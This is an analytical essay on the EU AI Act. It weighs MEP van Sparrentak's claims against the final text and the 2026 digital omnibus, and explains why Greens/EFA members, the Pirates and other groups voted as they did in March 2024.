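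Her complaint is therefore too broad as an account of what happened, but its central point is sound. Parliament had accepted a filter with an outside check, and negotiators removed the check in the trilogue. Lobbying may well explain the removal, though the governments in the Council had their own reasons for wanting lighter rules. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission has since drafted guidelines for classifying systems under Article 6.

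### What campaigners objected to

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, and Reclaim Your Face, a campaign against biometric mass surveillance, led much of the criticism of the biometric rules. They argued that the exceptions give governments a template for legalising live facial recognition. After the December deal, Ella Jakubowska of EDRi said it was hard to be excited about a law that took steps towards legalising it. The ban does remain intact in any country that passes no law allowing the exceptions, and countries may adopt stricter rules. But a government that wants the technology now knows which purposes its law can allow. Campaigners also objected to the weaker conditions for using facial recognition on recordings.

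This criticism comes closest to van Sparrentak's wish for stronger bans. Access Now and AlgorithmWatch also objected that companies could decide for themselves that their systems were not high-risk, which is almost exactly her complaint about the filter.

There is no such match on national security, which she did not address. The groups warned that a government could invoke the exclusion to use systems that the Act otherwise bans, and that outsiders would struggle to check whether the purpose really was national security.

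Her list of regrets also leaves out the law's treatment of migration, which EDRi, Access Now and migrants' rights groups considered one of its worst failures. The law classifies lie detectors and individual risk assessments at the border as high-risk but does not ban them. The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education. Border control areas don't count as publicly accessible spaces, so the ban on live facial recognition doesn't protect people there. The EU's large migration databases have until the end of 2030 to comply. Parliament's June 2023 position did not ban the profiling of migrants as security threats either, so the Council was not solely responsible for this gap in the December deal.

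### The law in December 2026

The original bans have applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2025. A year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The Commission clarified the bans in its guidelines and interpreted them fairly broadly on stadiums and welfare fraud. It also confirmed limits she had not mentioned, such as the one on administrative offences.

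The bigger change came with the "digital omnibus", the simplification law on which van Sparrentak was again her group's shadow rapporteur. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026)). It entered into force on 27 July (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)), less than a week before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

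Those duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including policing and benefits. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the sixteen-month delay to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The delay covers human oversight, the fundamental rights assessment and the conditions for searching recordings.

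The duties apply to a system that was on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The 2030 deadline predates the omnibus, which lets more systems benefit from it. A benefits office could introduce fraud-scoring software in November 2027 and have almost three years to provide the human oversight that van Sparrentak promised, though the bans would apply from the start.

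The right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the omnibus did not change Article 86. But the right depends on the definition of a high-risk system, and the rules that set that definition don't apply until December 2027. Someone who is refused a benefit today partly because of an algorithm probably has to rely on data protection law instead.

The omnibus also made it harder for the public to check why a company has exempted a system from the high-risk duties. The Commission had proposed to abolish registration for these systems. Parliament and the Council kept it, but companies no longer have to enter a summary of their reasons in the database. Authorities can still demand the full assessment, but journalists and campaigners will see only which exemption the company used.

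Other changes strengthened the law. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. General-purpose systems fall under the ban if such output is reasonably foreseeable and they lack adequate safeguards. The omnibus also lets more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. This processing is optional, but it could help expose discrimination like that in the Dutch scandal.

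The legal scholar Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says Brussels has only gained time (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026). Digital rights groups think the wider deregulation drive goes too far, while industry finds it too slow (Stan, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, 2026). Measured against van Sparrentak's claims, the delay is more than cosmetic, because it affects human oversight, one of the gains she was proudest of.

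Her claims about large AI companies match the law more closely. The omnibus left the testing duties for models in place. It also gave the AI Office sole supervision of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The office can inspect a company's premises in the EU, demand access to its systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies.

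## How the Greens/EFA group voted, and why some members dissented

On 13 March 2024 Parliament adopted the AI Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Members voted once on the whole law, through amendment 808, which contained the text agreed with the Council. In Greens/EFA, 58 members voted for it, including van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky, 6 voted against, and none abstained, according to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024).

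Another 8 members did not vote. The law therefore had the support of 91% of the 64 who voted and 81% of the group's 72 members. The 8 non-voters were probably absent rather than staying away to avoid taking a position, since the same 64 members took part in the roll-call votes immediately before and after this one.

Four of the six who voted against were Pirates: Patrick Breyer from Germany, and Markéta Gregorová, Marcel Kolaja and Mikuláš Peksa from Czechia. They were the only Pirates in Parliament, so this was a party position. The other two, Benoît Biteau and Damien Carême, were French. Members can later put on record that they meant to vote differently, but nobody in Greens/EFA did.

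It is unclear why Biteau and Carême voted against the law. Neither spoke in the debate, and no public statement of their reasons is known. They were not following a shared French Green position, because other French Greens, such as David Cormand, voted for it. Carême was evidently willing to break with the group, though that doesn't explain his objection to the AI Act. Earlier in the same session, he had been the only Greens/EFA member to join most of The Left in requesting votes on amendments to another law.

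### The Pirates and the lost ban

The Pirates had supported the law while it contained a full ban on live facial recognition. Breyer and Kolaja voted for Parliament's draft in committee on 11 May 2023, as did van Sparrentak and the eight other Greens/EFA members who took part (European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes*, 2023). When the full Parliament adopted its position that June, the Pirates welcomed the ban (European Pirates' *Historic vote*, 2023), and Greens/EFA also celebrated it.

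The split was public by 13 February 2024, when the two committees approved the negotiated text by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions (Agence Europe, *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*). Anna Cavazzini, a German Green who chaired the internal market committee, spoke of an "overwhelming majority" (Clark, *EU’s AI Act passes crucial parliament vote*, 2024). The Pirates announced the same day that they opposed the deal, but claimed to have protected fundamental rights and privacy "to a huge extent", for example through the ban on social scoring (European Pirates, *Pirates don’t support flawed AI Act*, 2024).

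Kolaja regretted having to vote no. He had negotiated rules on e-proctoring, software that monitors students during online exams. He said a badly trained system might treat noise from a dormitory corridor as evidence of cheating, and he had warned in February that such software could falsely accuse students with disabilities or dark skin. The Act classifies this software as high-risk. But national governments had added what he called a legal framework for widespread snooping with biometric cameras, and he concluded that "the negatives outweigh the positives" (European Pirates (2024)).

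Breyer was harsher in the plenary debate on 12 March. He asked members to imagine a Europe where everyone's face is scanned to find one wanted person, anyone could be arrested because of a mix-up, cameras automatically report unusual behaviour to the police, and an algorithm could accuse people of lying while they talk to an official. He said the Act did not forbid governments any of this, and that the EU apparently wanted to emulate China in domestic policy as well as in technology. Van Sparrentak had drawn the opposite conclusion from the deal in December, when she told Reuters that Europe was not following the Chinese surveillance state.

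Breyer also said in February that more than 6,000 people were wanted under European arrest warrants for offences on the Act's list, and that governments could use this to put any public space under permanent facial surveillance. He called the Act "an instruction manual" for biometric mass surveillance.

The text supports his claims about lie detectors at borders and facial recognition on recordings for petty offences. His claim that governments could classify people by race is more doubtful, because it depends on a broad reading of the law enforcement exemption.

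The trilogue, which the Pirates blamed for the weaker law, was not responsible for everything on Breyer's list. Parliament itself had rejected a ban on automated surveillance of behaviour in June 2023, by 306 votes to 277, with 38 abstentions.

### Lagodinsky's case for voting yes

Lagodinsky spoke shortly before Breyer and conceded much of the criticism. According to the European Parliament transcript, he called the law "weaker than the regulation that we, as this Parliament, have wished". He said he would have loved a complete ban on biometric facial recognition, or a comprehensive ban on using AI to observe people's behaviour. But he considered the law "better, much better, than no regulation at all".

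He added that Parliament had gained a ban on emotion recognition aimed at students and employees, assessments of the effect on fundamental rights, environmental obligations and rules for foundation models. He said the next task was to invest in AI made in Europe.

In his statement for Greens/EFA after the vote, he repeated that the protections against facial recognition "could have been more robust", but argued that the group had substantially improved the Commission's proposal on this and other points. He said, accurately, that the law banned "certain instances" of predictive policing and required rights assessments from "certain AI deployers". He added that AI used for migration counted as high-risk and therefore carried obligations.

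He was less careful in the chamber, where he said that indiscriminate mass surveillance was "no more possible". That was too strong, because the Act makes exceptions for police and excludes intelligence services.

### What governments could do without the Act

Lagodinsky and Breyer both regretted the exceptions to the ban. Lagodinsky thought a ban with exceptions still restrained governments, while Breyer thought the exceptions would make surveillance legitimate. Lagodinsky also compared the law with having no AI law, whereas Breyer mostly compared it with the ban Parliament had demanded.

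European law already limited police use of biometric data, so the alternative was not quite the "Wild West" that Lagodinsky described. The EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive allows police to process biometric data to identify someone only when this is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place. With narrow exceptions, police also need a basis in EU or national law. The European Convention on Human Rights limits them too. In July 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Glukhin v. Russia* that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's right to privacy by using facial recognition to identify, find and arrest him.

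But these rules left governments a lot of room. They did not impose a general ban on live facial recognition, limit it to a fixed list of purposes, or expressly require a judge to approve each search. A government could have passed a law allowing police to scan a shopping street for pickpockets. Courts might have struck down the law as unnecessary or disproportionate, but perhaps only after police had used it for years.

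The AI Act rules out that law because pickpocketing is not on its list of permitted purposes. For purposes on the list, the Act adds conditions to the older rules, which still apply, and police still need a national law. A government that wants live facial recognition therefore has fewer legal options with the Act than without it, so Lagodinsky has the better argument on this point.

His case is weaker for recordings, where the Act's conditions are looser and take effect later. On national security, the vote made little difference, because rejecting the Act would not have placed the intelligence services under new EU rules.

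Breyer's figure of 6,000 wanted people does not show that permanent surveillance would be lawful. Each authorisation must limit the time, the place and the people sought to what is strictly necessary. Police would need one authorisation after another to cover a city permanently, and an independent judge ought to refuse at some point. Breyer might reply that not every judge is independent, and the Pirates did mention Hungary. That is a serious weakness in the safeguard, but without the Act, people in a country that lacks independent judges would depend on the same courts to enforce the older rules.

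The claim that the Act legitimises surveillance is stronger as a political argument. Like the campaigners' warning about a template, it rests on the assumption that Parliament's approval will make national laws easier to pass. Whether this happens depends on how many governments adopt such laws and whether they would have done so anyway. The Pirates offered no evidence on either question, though in March 2024 it was too early to have much.

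Rejecting the deal might also have led to new negotiations rather than no law. Konečná, speaking for The Left, came close to this argument when she said it was better to be second than to signal that snooping on citizens was acceptable. But European elections were due that June, and most governments had resisted a full ban throughout the talks, so a second attempt could easily have produced a weaker text.

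The Pirates could vote against the law without endangering the parts they liked, because everyone expected it to pass, and it did, by a margin of 477 votes. Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak had less freedom because they had helped negotiate the deal, and other groups would have had little reason to make concessions to Greens who then voted against it.

### How other groups voted

The European Parliament figures by group place Greens/EFA firmly among the law's supporters:

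| Group | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote | Share of voters in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 153 | 1 | 4 | 20 | 97% |
| S&D (social democrats) | 129 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 99% |
| Renew Europe (liberals) | 80 | 2 | 7 | 13 | 90% |
| Greens/EFA | 58 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 91% |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 38 | 8 | 13 | 9 | 64% |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 41 | 1 | 11 | 6 | 77% |
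| The Left | 4 | 21 | 4 | 8 | 14% |
| Members without a group | 20 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 56% |

The social democrats had also wanted the full ban, but none of them voted against the law. Vitanov, who had argued for the ban in June 2023, voted for the final text.

The Left was the only group in which most voting members rejected the law, and its speakers' objections were much like the Pirates'. Cornelia Ernst said a long list of exceptions had hollowed out the ban on live facial recognition, and she objected to the lack of bans on AI at borders. Sandra Pereira said the exceptions legitimised a whole set of practices. She also feared that employers would use AI to exploit workers, a concern the Pirates did not raise. Ernst, by contrast, welcomed the law's better protection at work.

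But The Left had not supported Parliament's stricter draft either. In the May 2023 committee vote, four of its members, including Ernst and Konečná, voted against it and two abstained. So the trilogue cannot fully explain their opposition in March 2024, though it does explain why Breyer and Kolaja changed their votes. Malin Björk, also of The Left, abstained on the draft but voted for the weaker final law.

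### What a yes vote shows

Members had to accept or reject the law as a whole, so they could not approve the rules for ChatGPT and reject the exceptions for the police. A yes vote therefore shows only that a member preferred adopting the law to rejecting it, or was at least willing to follow the group.

Lacapelle, of the far-right Identity and Democracy group, welcomed the police uses of AI that Lagodinsky had wanted to ban, yet both voted for the law. Hahn, who had negotiated for Renew, shared much of Lagodinsky's regret about surveillance but abstained. She also thought the law did too little for innovation, which may have decided her vote.

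The votes on individual amendments in June 2023 are better evidence of what members thought about particular uses of AI than the March 2024 vote on the whole law. Van Sparrentak had wanted stronger bans, as her speech the day before the March vote shows, but the roll call shows only that she accepted the compromise. Similarly, a no vote does not show that a member opposed every part of the law. Kolaja voted against it even though it contained the protection for students he had negotiated.
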